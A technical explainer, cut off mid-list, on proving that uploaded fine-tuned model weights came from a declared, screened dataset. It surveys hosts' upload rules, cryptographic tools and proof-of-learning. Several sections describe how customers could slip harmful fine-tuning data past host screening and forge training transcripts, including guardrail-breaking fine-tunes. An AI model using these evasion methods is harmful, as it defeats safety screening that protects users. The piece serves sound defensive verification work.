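# Proving that uploaded model weights came from a declared, screened dataset

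## Uploaded weights and the data check they skip

The behavior of a large language model depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most organizations start from a base model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of their own examples. Many then rent servers from a host, a company that runs customers' models on its own machines. Some hosts also do the fine-tuning, so they can check the customer's examples for harmful content before training starts. A customer who fine-tunes elsewhere and uploads the finished weights skips that check. One proposed way to close this gap is to require a provenance proof, which is evidence that the uploaded weights resulted from a stated base model, dataset and training procedure.

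### What fine-tuning does to a model

Training consists of many small corrections. The training software feeds the model a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number for how far the model's output falls from the wanted output. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. One such correction is a training step:

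$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t, B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ the batch, $\nabla L$ the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight), and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the step size.

A toy model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $y$ as $w \cdot x$. The weight starts at 0, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. On the example $x = 1$, $y = 2$, the gradient is $(0 \cdot 1 - 2) \cdot 1 = -2$, so one step moves the weight from 0 to 0.2.

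A real run repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times, usually passing through the whole dataset more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples for fine-tuning, and its sample job uses a batch of one example and ten epochs, which would make 100 steps. OpenAI also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at the end of every epoch and keeps the last three. Checkpoints matter for provenance because, unless someone also logs the steps, they are the only record of how the weights changed between the base model and the final version.

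Many customers do not change the base model at all. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each large matrix of weights $W$ as it was and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product the software adds to it (up to a scaling factor):

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 entries, or 1/256 as many. The resulting file, called the adapter, is small enough to send easily, and a host that already has the base model needs nothing else from the customer.

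### Two routes to a hosted model

In a hosted job, the customer sends the host a file of examples and picks a base model, and the host does the training. The customer never handles the weights, but that alone does not make the result safe. Stanford HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reported in a policy brief that ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to break the safety guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public fine-tuning service. The model is old now, but the finding explains why a host would want to check the examples before training.

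Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models, screens fine-tuning jobs twice, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* as it stood in 2025. Microsoft first checks the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The job fails if any content is above a preset severity level, which the customer cannot adjust. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the finished model and blocks deployment if harmful replies are too frequent.

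Because the host holds the training file, it can give specific reasons for rejecting it. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) includes a rejection notice with a count of 70 for violence and a reference to the line numbers of the offending samples. Ayala's organization needed the violent examples to train a classifier. Customers in that position have an honest reason to train elsewhere.

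OpenAI's service followed the same pattern. *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a notice that the moderation system had blocked a training file, either for containing too many examples that violated the usage policies or for attempting to create outputs that would. A job log in another forum post, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, also shows the second check. The software saved checkpoints at steps 873 and 1,746, then began evaluating the new model against the policies. The evaluation repeatedly hit an internal error, and the job was marked as failed although training had finished.

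OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it shut out organizations that had never used the service, and it will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Some of the service's customers will presumably move to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and train.

In an upload, the customer trains the model on machines of its own choosing, then gives the host the weights and a few short files on how to load them. The host receives no training examples, so it has no data to screen.

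Microsoft offers both routes. On one, it counts the violent lines in a training file. On the other, its Foundry platform runs customers' own models on servers operated by the hosting company Fireworks AI. When Microsoft announced this service in 2026, it invited customers to upload fine-tuned weights "trained elsewhere". Microsoft states in its instructions that it does not evaluate the safety of models on this service, and that customers are solely responsible for any safety evaluation before they put a model into production.

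### What hosts ask of an uploader

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has accepted finished weights on Bedrock, its service for running models, since April 2024, when it opened a preview for "models customized anywhere" (*Custom Model Import for Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). As of August 2026, AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* required the uploader to supply the weights, a configuration file describing the model's structure, and the files of the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model processes. AWS tells customers to comply with any license that applies to the model but does not ask what they trained it on. It also accepts models "pretrained from scratch", which have no base model to declare.

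The other hosts' instructions differ mainly in detail. They include Google Cloud's *Deploy models with custom weights*, Fireworks AI's *Custom Models*, and the upload pages of Together AI, which runs open models for customers, and Cloudflare, a network company that accepts LoRA adapters.

| Host | What the uploader supplies | Stated limits and checks | Instructions as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Full weights, configuration, tokenizer | Listed architectures; under 200 GB for text models, 100 GB for multimodal ones | August 2026 |
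| Google Cloud | Full weights, configuration, tokenizer | Listed base models; no quantized models (weights stored at reduced precision) | 2 December 2026 |
| Fireworks AI | Full weights, configuration and tokenizer; or an adapter, its configuration and the name of its base model | Listed architectures; adapter rank from 4 to 64 | September 2026 |
| Together AI | An adapter, its configuration and a supported base model; or a full model | File format; compatibility of adapter and base model | 29 November 2026 |
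| Cloudflare | An adapter and its configuration | Rank up to 32; under 300 MB; exact file names | Undated |
| Microsoft (Foundry) | Full weights only | Listed architectures | May 2026 |

None of the six hosts asks for a dataset, a training log or any other evidence about training data. A search of hosts' published documentation in early December 2026 found no other host that does. A host could inspect uploads without announcing it, so these findings cover only published requirements.

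The checks that hosts publish test whether a model will load and run. Together AI accepts an adapter "whether or not you trained it on Together AI" and validates only its format and its fit with the base model. Fireworks AI runs a sample image through an uploaded vision model at startup to catch missing configuration files. It also lets the customer name an adapter's base model, and it ignores any fields in the adapter's configuration that it doesn't need, so adding a record of the training data there would have no effect. Fireworks AI asks for the web address of a matching public model only when the customer wants to continue training on its own system, and doesn't require one to serve the model.

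### Why the host cannot read the data off the weights

If a host could recover the training examples from uploaded weights, it could screen uploads much as it screens training files. One obstacle is that different examples can produce the same weights. In the toy model, the example $x = 1$, $y = 2$ moved the weight from 0 to 0.2. The example $x = 2$, $y = 1$ gives the gradient $(0 \cdot 2 - 1) \cdot 2 = -2$, so it also moves the weight to 0.2, as does every other example with $x \cdot y = 2$. Anyone who sees only the 0.2 cannot tell which example the customer used.

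Such exact coincidences are much rarer with billions of weights, but thousands of training steps make a second obstacle larger. Each step adjusts the same weights, and the adjustment depends on where the earlier steps left them. A host that has the base model can subtract it from the upload to get the total change, and an adapter gives the host that change directly. However, no general method exists for splitting the total back into the texts that caused it.

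Researchers have partial methods for checking what a model was trained on. They can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages it has memorized, or estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. These methods can turn up a suspicious passage, but they cannot establish that harmful data was absent, which is what screening is meant to ensure. The host can also test the model's behavior directly, as Microsoft does at the end of a hosted job, but such a test covers only the prompts the tester thinks to try. These limits make it appealing to ask the customer for the model's history.

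### The tools a proof can use

Every kind of provenance proof needs a way to pin down which dataset and which weights it is about. A cryptographic hash function does this. It turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string, and the same file always gives the same string. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 hexadecimal digits:

- "hello" gives 2cf24dba…938b9824
- "Hello" gives 185f8db3…26381969

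Two files that differ by a single bit have SHA-256 hashes with nothing visible in common, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A customer who sends the host a dataset's hash before training therefore cannot later swap in another dataset without the host noticing. A hash used this way is called a commitment. If outsiders might guess the contents, the customer adds a long random string before hashing, so that nobody can confirm a guess by hashing it. A commitment does not show that the customer trained on the dataset.

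If a dataset is hashed all at once, checking one record means hashing everything again. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four training examples, the customer hashes each one, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. The root commits the customer to all four examples. To show that the third example belongs to the set, the customer sends that example, the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two, and the host recomputes the root and compares. The number of hashes sent grows very slowly with the size of the set, reaching only 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, for about a million examples. A host can spot-check records, or pieces of a checkpoint, without fetching everything.

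A signer creates a digital signature by using a private key to compute a signature on a message, or more often on its hash. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. This lets the host confirm who vouched for a statement and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature is valid even if the statement is false, which is a problem when the signer is the customer whose claim the host needs to check.

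Zero-knowledge proofs are aimed at that weakness because they concern the computation itself. Such a proof convinces a verifier that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. A provenance proof might show that running a given training program on a dataset with a given hash, starting from a given base model, produces weights with a given hash. The prover turns every arithmetic operation of the program into equations, and the verifier checks random combinations of them. A false claim can still pass by luck, but only with a small probability that the designers can state in advance, a property called soundness. The host benefits mainly because checking the proof can take far less work than repeating the training. The secrecy adds little if the host has already screened the dataset and will receive the weights anyway. The customer has to do a great deal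 of extra computation to produce the proof.

The remaining tool is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot interfere with the code running there. The processor holds a signing key that traces back to its manufacturer. It uses the key to sign an attestation, a statement of which code ran inside (identified by its hash) and which measurements that code reported, such as the hashes of the dataset it read and the weights it wrote. The host checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. The host then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the customer's word, and to assume that the customer cannot break into the machine, which may be in the customer's own building.

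### No accepted proof, no hosting

The proposal makes these tools a requirement for uploading weights. A customer declares a base model and a dataset and submits the dataset to the host, which screens it and records its hash. The customer can train the model anywhere, then uploads the weights with a provenance proof tied to that hash. The host runs the model only if it accepts the proof. Whether a host should impose this rule depends on what it would cost and whom it would stop. The first step, though, is to decide what the proof must establish, since a customer could train on the declared dataset and then on a second one that the host never sees.

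## What a provenance proof has to establish

A customer might want to host an adapter for an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. The customer declares 50,000 training examples, and the host screens them and finds nothing wrong. One pass through them in batches of 8 takes 6,250 steps. The customer also trains on 200 harmful examples that the host has never seen, which adds 25 steps, or 0.4% of the whole run. Ten examples were enough to break the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so 200 could easily be enough here.

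This customer could prove that the adapter came from training on the declared dataset, but the host needs a claim that covers more than that.

### The links of the claim

The longer claim has five links, and a customer can break any one of them while leaving the other four intact.

| Link | What has to be true | How the customer can break only this link |
|---|---|---|
| File | The uploaded adapter is the one the run produced | Train honestly, then upload a different adapter |
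| Start | Training began from the stated base model | Declare a fresh adapter, but continue from one that somebody else had already trained |
| Procedure | The stated training program ran on the declared dataset | Declare 50,000 polite refusals, then reverse the sign of every update, which pushes the model away from refusing |
| Exclusivity | Nothing except the declared dataset changed the weights between start and finish | Add the 25 undeclared steps |
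| Screening | The dataset in the proof is the one the host screened | Submit one file for screening, then prove an honest run on another |

The file link is the easiest to check, because the host has the file and can hash it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a similar check for a public data trust, which would license training data to AI developers and verify that they trained on no other data. After verifying a model, the trust would send a hash of its weights to the developer's compute provider, which would refuse to deploy weights with any other hash.

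Chan and colleagues were considering models trained from scratch, so they wanted a statistical test that the initial weights look random. Any fine-tuned model should fail that test. For a fine-tuned model, a host instead needs to know that the starting weights exactly match the published base weights. With an adapter, this mostly happens automatically, because the host applies the adapter to its own copy of the base model. But the adapter has starting values too. LoRA training normally sets $B$ to zero, so that $BA$ is zero and the run begins exactly at the base model. If a customer starts from any other $B$, whatever produced it also influences the run.

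The procedure link matters because a training program can contain information that isn't in the dataset. If the customer writes the 200 harmful examples into the program's source code, the model learns them even though the program runs on the declared dataset. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a system for certifying training runs, guards against this by extracting the update step as a closed program of bounded size. More simply, a host could accept only training programs that it has published itself.

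*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says, "Verification of training is hollow without credible claims about the data." Most research on proofs of training does not try to establish those claims. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes an authenticated dataset, treats a prover who freely chooses or forges it as outside the threat model, and describes this as consistent with earlier work. A host can reasonably make this assumption only if it recorded the dataset's hash itself when it screened the data. Because training programs read token numbers rather than text, either the host has to hash the tokenized examples or the customer also has to prove that the tokens came from the hashed text.

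Exclusivity is the hardest link to prove because it requires ruling out every undeclared influence on the weights, not just other datasets. Cisco (2026) lists distillation teachers, synthetic training data and reward signals among the things a model can inherit besides its base weights. In distillation, a customer trains the adapter to imitate another model, sometimes by matching that model's output probabilities, which a text filter cannot screen.

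In one case, proving exclusivity takes no extra work. If the training program is fixed and deterministic, and the host knows that running it on the declared inputs gives exactly the uploaded weights, then the 25 extra steps either did not happen or did not affect the final weights. Undeclared data can go undetected when the host checks only some of the steps or accepts weights that are merely close.

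### The game between customer and host

Cryptographers state requirements like these as a game between a prover, here the customer, and a verifier, here the host. The prover wants the verifier to accept a claim and may cheat. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), a paper on auditing privacy-preserving machine learning, has a compact version. A public training algorithm $T$ takes a dataset $D$ and the run's randomness $r$ (data order, starting values and so on) and outputs weights:

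$$W \leftarrow T(D, r)$$

The prover supplies a commitment to $D$, $r$ and $W$ together with a proof, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol is complete if the verifier accepts an honest prover's proof. It is sound if no prover with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted when $W$ did not come from $T(D, r)$ or the commitment is invalid. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. For example, a verifier that rejects every proof is perfectly sound.

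*ZKBoost* (2026), which covers proofs for a method based on decision trees, words soundness a little differently. A prover who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which training yields the model, but need not have trained on that dataset. In the toy model from the previous section, a customer who trained on $x = 1$, $y = 2$ can correctly prove that $x = 2$, $y = 1$ leads to the weight 0.2. The host might not care, since the weight is the same either way, but it should if the customer can work backwards from harmful weights to an innocent-looking dataset that leads to them.

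When the verifier checks only part of a run, soundness depends on how much the prover falsified. Liu and Sharma bound the chance of acceptance as a function of $k$, the number of recorded steps that do not follow from the declared update rule. Suppose the host recomputes each recorded step with probability 1%, the rate in their experiments, and always recognizes a false one. If the customer hides one undeclared step inside each of 25 recorded steps, the host misses all 25 with probability $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%. If the customer puts all 25 undeclared steps between two neighboring records, only one recorded step is false, and the host misses it with probability 99% unless something else reveals it. The customer has trained on the same 200 examples in both cases. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the 1% rate for amounts of tampering large enough to count as poisoning, but they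 spread the tampering evenly over the run.

### Proof of ownership

Some protocols guarantee only that cheating takes more computation than honest training, which is weaker than soundness against every feasible cheat. Proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme on which much of the work on replay builds, is one example, because it was originally designed to settle ownership disputes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes how a developer could use the proof to show that they had spent the computation needed to train a model, for instance after somebody stole it. The thief has the final weights but not the training history. If inventing a history takes as much computation as training, a thief who wants to claim ownership saves no computation by stealing the weights.

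A host worries about a very different adversary. The customer in the running example did the training, kept every checkpoint, and spent 0.4% more computation than the declared run required. This customer is not trying to save money and might willingly pay for the whole run twice. A proof of ownership should succeed here, because the customer did produce the adapter.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, drew this distinction when they defined Proof-of-Training-Data. Proof-of-learning has to withstand only adversaries who use less computation than the original run, while their definition covers every computationally feasible adversary. In their setting an honest prover trains on dataset $D^*$ with hyperparameters $H^*$ (the choice of model, optimizer, loss function, random seeds and other settings) and obtains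 weights $W^*$ and a witness $E^*$, meaning evidence of the computation. They use the series of saved checkpoints as the witness. The verifier $V$ outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject, and has to meet two conditions:

$$\Pr[V(D^*, H^*, E^*, W^*) = 1] \ge 1 - \delta_1$$

$$\Pr[V(D, H, E, W^*) = 0] \ge 1 - \delta_2 \quad \text{for every feasible spoof } (D, H, E) \text{ with } D \ne D^*$$

Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must be far below one half. The first condition, completeness, allows for occasional failure because hardware noise prevents two training runs from ending in exactly the same weights, so a verifier who recomputes anything needs some tolerance. The second condition, soundness, defines a lie as $D \ne D^*$. In the running example, the true dataset has 50,200 examples and the declared one has 50,000, so a protocol that met the definition would catch the customer. It would also have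 to catch a customer who hid a single example, so the definition includes exclusivity, meaning that the model was trained on no undeclared data.

The definition does not fully cover the procedure link. A customer who truthfully declares the 50,000 refusals but lies about the sign of the updates still has $D = D^*$, so the second condition does not apply. Choi and colleagues mention a stricter, related problem in which the verifier must also check the hyperparameters. A host needs either a solution to that problem or control over the training program.

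They split the task into uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means that the prover cannot find a second dataset that would produce $W^*$ through honest training, even with a great deal of time. The toy model fails this badly because any example with $x \cdot y = 2$ leads to $W^*$. Large models also fail if the host sets no rules for valid runs, because a customer can declare the finished weights as the starting point and present a run that barely changes them. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data. The customer with the 25 extra steps violates faithfulness because the 6,250 declared steps do not lead from each checkpoint to the next, even though the checkpoints are real.

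A host could check faithfulness completely by repeating the whole training run. Choi and colleagues rule this out for large models because it takes too much compute, and they concede that a verifier who uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a spoof that differs from the truth in only a few data points. Their own protocol uses heuristics to detect deviations in a substantial fraction of the data, and they state that it misses small additions. Training an adapter takes far less compute than the runs they had in mind, so full repetition is more realistic for a host than it was for them.

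They also list weaker goals that a verifier might settle for. One is to confirm that a model trained on $n$ examples of a declared kind did not also train on $kn$ examples of a forbidden kind, for some chosen $k$ (0.004 in the running example). If ten harmful examples are enough, as they were for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a host with a declared dataset of this size needs $k = 0.0002$, and the 2023 protocol does not come close to verifying that.

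The definition leaves out what happens after a rejection. Choi and colleagues assume a prover who lies only when very likely to escape detection. That describes a company with a reputation to lose, but a customer who can open a new account after each rejection may be willing to lie with a much lower chance of success.

### Traces of data in the finished model

Some methods look for signs of the data in the finished model instead of checking the history of the run. Chan and colleagues suggested that the data trust plant secret pairs of inputs and keys in the data it hands out. A model trained on the data should answer a planted input with its key, and other models should not. A host could plant such pairs among the 50,000 declared examples, but the customer's adapter would reproduce them and pass even with the 200 harmful examples still in the training data. Chan and colleagues noted that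 a developer could train on both the trust's data and its own. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying outsourced training, concludes that such methods help with accountability and with verifying that somebody used certain data, but do not establish that the trainer followed the declared process.

Membership inference estimates whether a particular record was in the training data, and it doesn't require planting anything in that data. The tester typically compares the model's loss on the record with its loss on similar records the model has never seen. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorized the record. Reuel and colleagues list this as a possible way to verify training data. They also list as an open problem how to verify that a dataset was not used.

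The first problem in the running example is that the host has the 50,000 declared examples but not the 200 others it wants to know about. Choi and colleagues tested a memorization check on simulated attacks of this kind. The undeclared data did not visibly change the results because the check could examine only declared examples. In 2026, Liu and Sharma compared their system with the same kind of check and also found that the check could not reliably detect added data.

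The host might instead test the adapter against a large library of known harmful texts. Assume the library has one million texts and the test wrongly flags 1% of texts that weren't in the training data. An honest customer's adapter then triggers about 10,000 flags. If a dishonest customer took all 200 harmful examples from the library and the test finds half of them, the total rises to about 10,100. If the errors are independent, chance alone moves the count by about 100 either way, so the host can't reject the dishonest customer without rejecting many honest ones. These error rates are invented, and a better test would improve the numbers. But the example generously assumes that every harmful example is in the library, when a customer can reword them.

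Single records are noisy evidence, and Choi and colleagues pool many examples before concluding which data a checkpoint came from. They found that memorization of a passage peaks right after training on it and then gradually fades. Harmful examples from early in the run therefore leave a fainter trace in the final adapter, which is all the host sees. A positive result is also ambiguous, because the base model's developer may have trained on the same text before the customer downloaded the model. The host can reduce this ambiguity by running the test on the base model as well.

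### Lineage tests

A lineage test compares two sets of weights and estimates whether one model descends from the other or both share an ancestor. Cisco has released an open-source lineage test called the Model Provenance Kit (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 30 April 2026). The kit first compares the models' structural descriptions. If that comparison is inconclusive, it computes five signals from the weights. These include the geometry of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent pieces of text), the values in the small normalization layers, and the direct correlation between corresponding weights, which is close to zero for models trained independently. The kit combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1 and treats models that score 0.70 or higher as related.

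Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, including quantized copies and models with merged LoRA adapters. The kit got four pairs wrong. Help Net Security reports 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall, which implies that it missed three related pairs and matched one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. The benchmark is small and Cisco's own, but the signal is strong in this task.

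The kit would score the honest adapter and the one with 25 extra steps almost identically. Cisco chose several of its signals because they survive fine-tuning, so those signals also hide differences between a clean fine-tune and a harmful one. LoRA usually leaves the embeddings and normalization layers unchanged, so the signals taken from them would be identical. Cisco also did not design the kit to verify training data. Its Model Provenance Constitution, which defines what counts as a relationship between models, limits provenance to the derivation of weights and excludes shared training data.

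A lineage test can still support part of the claim about where training started. When a customer uploads full weights and names a base model, the host can use the test to check whether the upload belongs to that model's family. But the host cannot tell from the score whether training started from the original base model or from a harmful fine-tune of it.

### Merged, quantized and downloaded weights

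Customers often process weights after training, so a proof about the training run no longer matches the uploaded file. In the simplest case, a customer merges the adapter into the base model and uploads the sum, $W + BA$. The host can ask for the adapter, repeat the addition and compare the result with the upload, allowing for rounding.

Merging can also mean blending separately trained models, often by averaging their weights. In the running example, the customer could train one adapter on the 50,000 declared examples and another on the 200 harmful ones, then upload a blend. The declared run would be genuine and include no harmful examples. The file link breaks after training, so a host that verified only the run would miss the break. To accept a blend, the host needs a proof for each model in it and has to redo the blending itself.

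Quantization changes the file's hash, so an honest customer who uploads a quantized model fails the file check even with a valid proof for the original weights. The simplest remedy is for the host to require the original weights and quantize them itself, or to refuse quantized models, as Google Cloud already does for technical reasons. The host could instead accept a quantized file that is close enough to the proven one, but it would have to decide how close, and it would lose the exact match that ruled out undeclared data. Lineage tests avoid this problem because they need only resemblance. Cisco's kit recognized every ordinary quantized copy in its benchmark.

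Downloaded adapters are difficult for honest customers, who have no checkpoints, no data order and perhaps no idea what the training data was. Unlike the running example, this case can have provenance without ownership. If the original trainer published a sound proof over a dataset that the host can screen, the host should accept the adapter, even though the customer could never prove having trained it. The proof must be one that a third party can pass on, because a protocol in which the host sends the trainer fresh challenges needs the original trainer to be available and willing. Records are often missing as well. According to Cisco, organizations that download and fine-tune open models often keep no clear account of what they changed.

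If the customer trains the downloaded adapter further on the 50,000 screened examples, the customer can prove all 6,250 new steps. But the proof would start from an adapter whose training data nobody has declared, so the host would have to treat the whole upload as unproven unless the original trainer can supply the proof for the earlier training.

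## Proof-of-learning: replaying a run, forging it and repairing the check

A host that doubts whether 6,250 declared steps produced an adapter can repeat some of the steps and compare the results. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) builds a protocol on this idea to settle ownership disputes over stolen models and to check the work of untrusted computers that share a training job. In both cases the cheat wants to avoid the work of training, but a customer who adds undeclared data is willing to do it, so some of the protocol's weaknesses matter much more to a host than others.

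### What the trainer logs and the verifier repeats

Proof-of-learning leaves the training itself alone and only adds logging. The trainer's transcript contains:

- a checkpoint every $k$ steps
- the position in the dataset of every example in every batch
- a hash of those examples
- the settings at every step, such as the learning rate and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes)

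The trainer encrypts the transcript for the verifier, signs it, and can publish it with a timestamp, so that a thief who copies it cannot claim to have had it first. The trainer may also hold back the examples until the verifier asks for particular batches, and the hashes then prevent the trainer from substituting different examples.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims a random start, the verifier uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how well each layer's weights fit the stated distribution. The test is strict enough that, in Jia and colleagues' experiments, one network's weights failed it after a single training step and another's after seven steps on average. If training began from an existing model, the trainer must also supply a transcript for that model, and so on back to a random start. If each honest transcript passes 95% of the time, all five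 transcripts in a chain of five pass only 77% of the time.

Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints and picks the $Q$ segments with the largest movement in each epoch. Honest training mostly moves in small steps, while a forger who joins two unrelated histories leaves a large jump. For each segment, the verifier loads the recorded weights $W_t$, carries out the $k$ declared steps on the declared batches, and obtains its own result $W'_{t+k}$. The segment passes if

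$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The verifier rejects the transcript if any segment fails.

A run of $E$ epochs with $S$ steps each produces $ES/k$ checkpoints, and the verifier repeats $EQk$ steps. Jia and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and the larger ResNet-50, training each on 50,000 images for 200 epochs of 390 steps. With $Q = 1$, the formulas give these costs for a run of that length:

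| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints stored | Steps repeated | Share of the run repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.26% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 7,800 | 10% |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 78,000 | 100% |

Many trainers save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so the last row needs no extra storage, but it doesn't reduce the verifier's computation. Storing the weights at half precision halves the space and adds little error. The verifier also needs to see the training examples. Even in the first row, the 200 batches the verifier repeats would cover about 40% of the dataset, because they come from different epochs and mostly contain different images. A host that has screened the dataset already has all of it.

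### Why repeating a run gives different weights

A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it combines partial sums can vary between runs, chip models and software versions. The difference is tiny at first, but it can grow with every training step because each gradient depends on the current weights.

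Jia and colleagues represented this by adding a random noise term $z_t$ to each training step:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla L(W_t, B_t) + z_t$$

They showed that if the noise has the same distribution at every step and is independent between steps, the uncertainty about where a run ends grows in proportion to the number of steps. To measure it, they repeated runs with the same starting weights and data order, then divided the error by the distance between two models trained with different random starts and data orders. An error of 1 means that the repeated run ended as far from the original as an unrelated model would.

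| Network | One step at a time | Whole run | Whole run in PyTorch's deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |

PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode that allows only reproducible operations. This mode reduced the error for ResNet-20 but not for ResNet-50, probably because most of ResNet-50's noise came from sources the mode doesn't control. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues suggested that random-number generators that depend only on a seed could remove much of the remaining noise.

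Because of noise, a verifier replays short segments from recorded checkpoints and allows a tolerance. The tolerance must exceed the largest honest error, so that honest trainers pass, but stay well below the distance between unrelated models. It depends on the hardware, the network, the checkpoint interval and the training settings, so the verifier has to calibrate it for each kind of run. In *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues could get errors about ten times smaller only by creating and verifying a transcript on the same machine. A host might get part of this reduction by prescribing the GPU model and software versions, though many customers would find that inconvenient.

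A hash can commit the trainer to the recorded checkpoints, but noise gives even a close replay a different hash, so the verifier has to compare the weights themselves.

### Why forging looked like a bad bargain

Jia and colleagues considered how a thief might work backwards from stolen weights to the missing training history. To find the weights before the last step, the thief must solve an equation in which the unknown weights also determine the gradient. Each attempt requires computing at least one gradient, so going backwards should take at least as much computation as training forwards. They could not prove this for every numerical method, so they stated it as a conjecture. When they ran 50 steps backwards on ResNet-20, the one-step error was 0.048, compared with 0.001 for honest training. The starting weights they reached also failed the test for a random start.

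The thief could instead train a new model briefly from a random start and then jump to the stolen one. The jump was about as large as the distance between unrelated models, so a verifier who checks only the largest weight change in each epoch would find it. A verifier who picked 200 steps at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

Jia and colleagues saw that a forger who knows $Q$ could get around their rule by making $Q$ large but legitimate movements in every epoch, since the verifier would check only those. They proposed using a larger $Q$, adding some random checks, or testing the model's accuracy along the way.

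Their argument assumed that producing a transcript that passes takes as much computation as training, that knowing the final weights gives a forger no advantage, and that the forger cannot choose the data to fit the weights. None of these assumptions held in the form the protocol needed.

### Forgeries that cost almost nothing

Zhang and colleagues published the first forgeries in 2021. They used invented checkpoints and altered data so that the discrepancies stayed within the tolerance. Fang and colleagues replied that the reported errors were so small that the forger and the verifier had probably used the same machine. They also objected that Zhang and colleagues had let the forger choose the checkpoint interval, which is the verifier's job. With an interval of ten steps, the attack failed on one of the two image datasets.

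The reply also conceded that a forger could exploit the tolerance, the rule for selecting segments, and public access to the training data. It attributed these weaknesses to the verifier's reliance on settings that the trainer reports and the verifier cannot check. Fang and colleagues expected that releasing only timestamped hashes of the data would greatly reduce the threat.

That was too optimistic. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) demonstrated two new forgeries that don't need the training data.

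One of them exploits the fixed tolerance. The check tests only whether two sets of weights are close, so any recorded movement much smaller than the tolerance will pass, whatever produced it. In the toy model with a single weight, suppose the tolerance is 0.02. An honest step takes the weight from 0.2 to 0.38, the verifier's replay gives 0.379, and the segment passes with a difference of 0.001. A forged transcript records a movement from 0.2 to 0.205, and the replay gives 0.201. This segment also passes, with a difference of 0.004, although the recorded movement is five times as large as the replayed one.

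Fang and colleagues' forgery takes about one forward pass (running the model once without training it) per recorded segment. An ordinary training step takes about three, so an honest segment of 100 steps takes about 300. The forged errors stayed far below the tolerance even though the verifier could replay every segment, so more replay would not have helped. A smaller tolerance would not help much either, because a forger can make the recorded movements even smaller, while honest trainers would start to fail the check.

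The other forgery exploits the weakness that Jia and colleagues had noticed in the selection rule. The verifier computes the largest movements from the trainer's own transcript, so the trainer decides which segments get checked. With $Q = 5$, Fang and colleagues made five segments genuine in every epoch and invented the rest, and the verifier picked only the genuine ones. If an epoch has 39 segments, this forger does real training for about an eighth of them.

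Producing a transcript that passes can therefore take far less computation than training. Both forgeries also start from the final weights, so knowing them gives a forger an advantage against the protocol as Jia and colleagues designed it.

It may not be an advantage in producing a valid history, meaning one in which every step really follows from the declared data. Fang and colleagues tried three ways of steering a new training run towards known weights:

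- They reordered the training data. No single example moved the new model closer to the target, either at the start or after 200 epochs.
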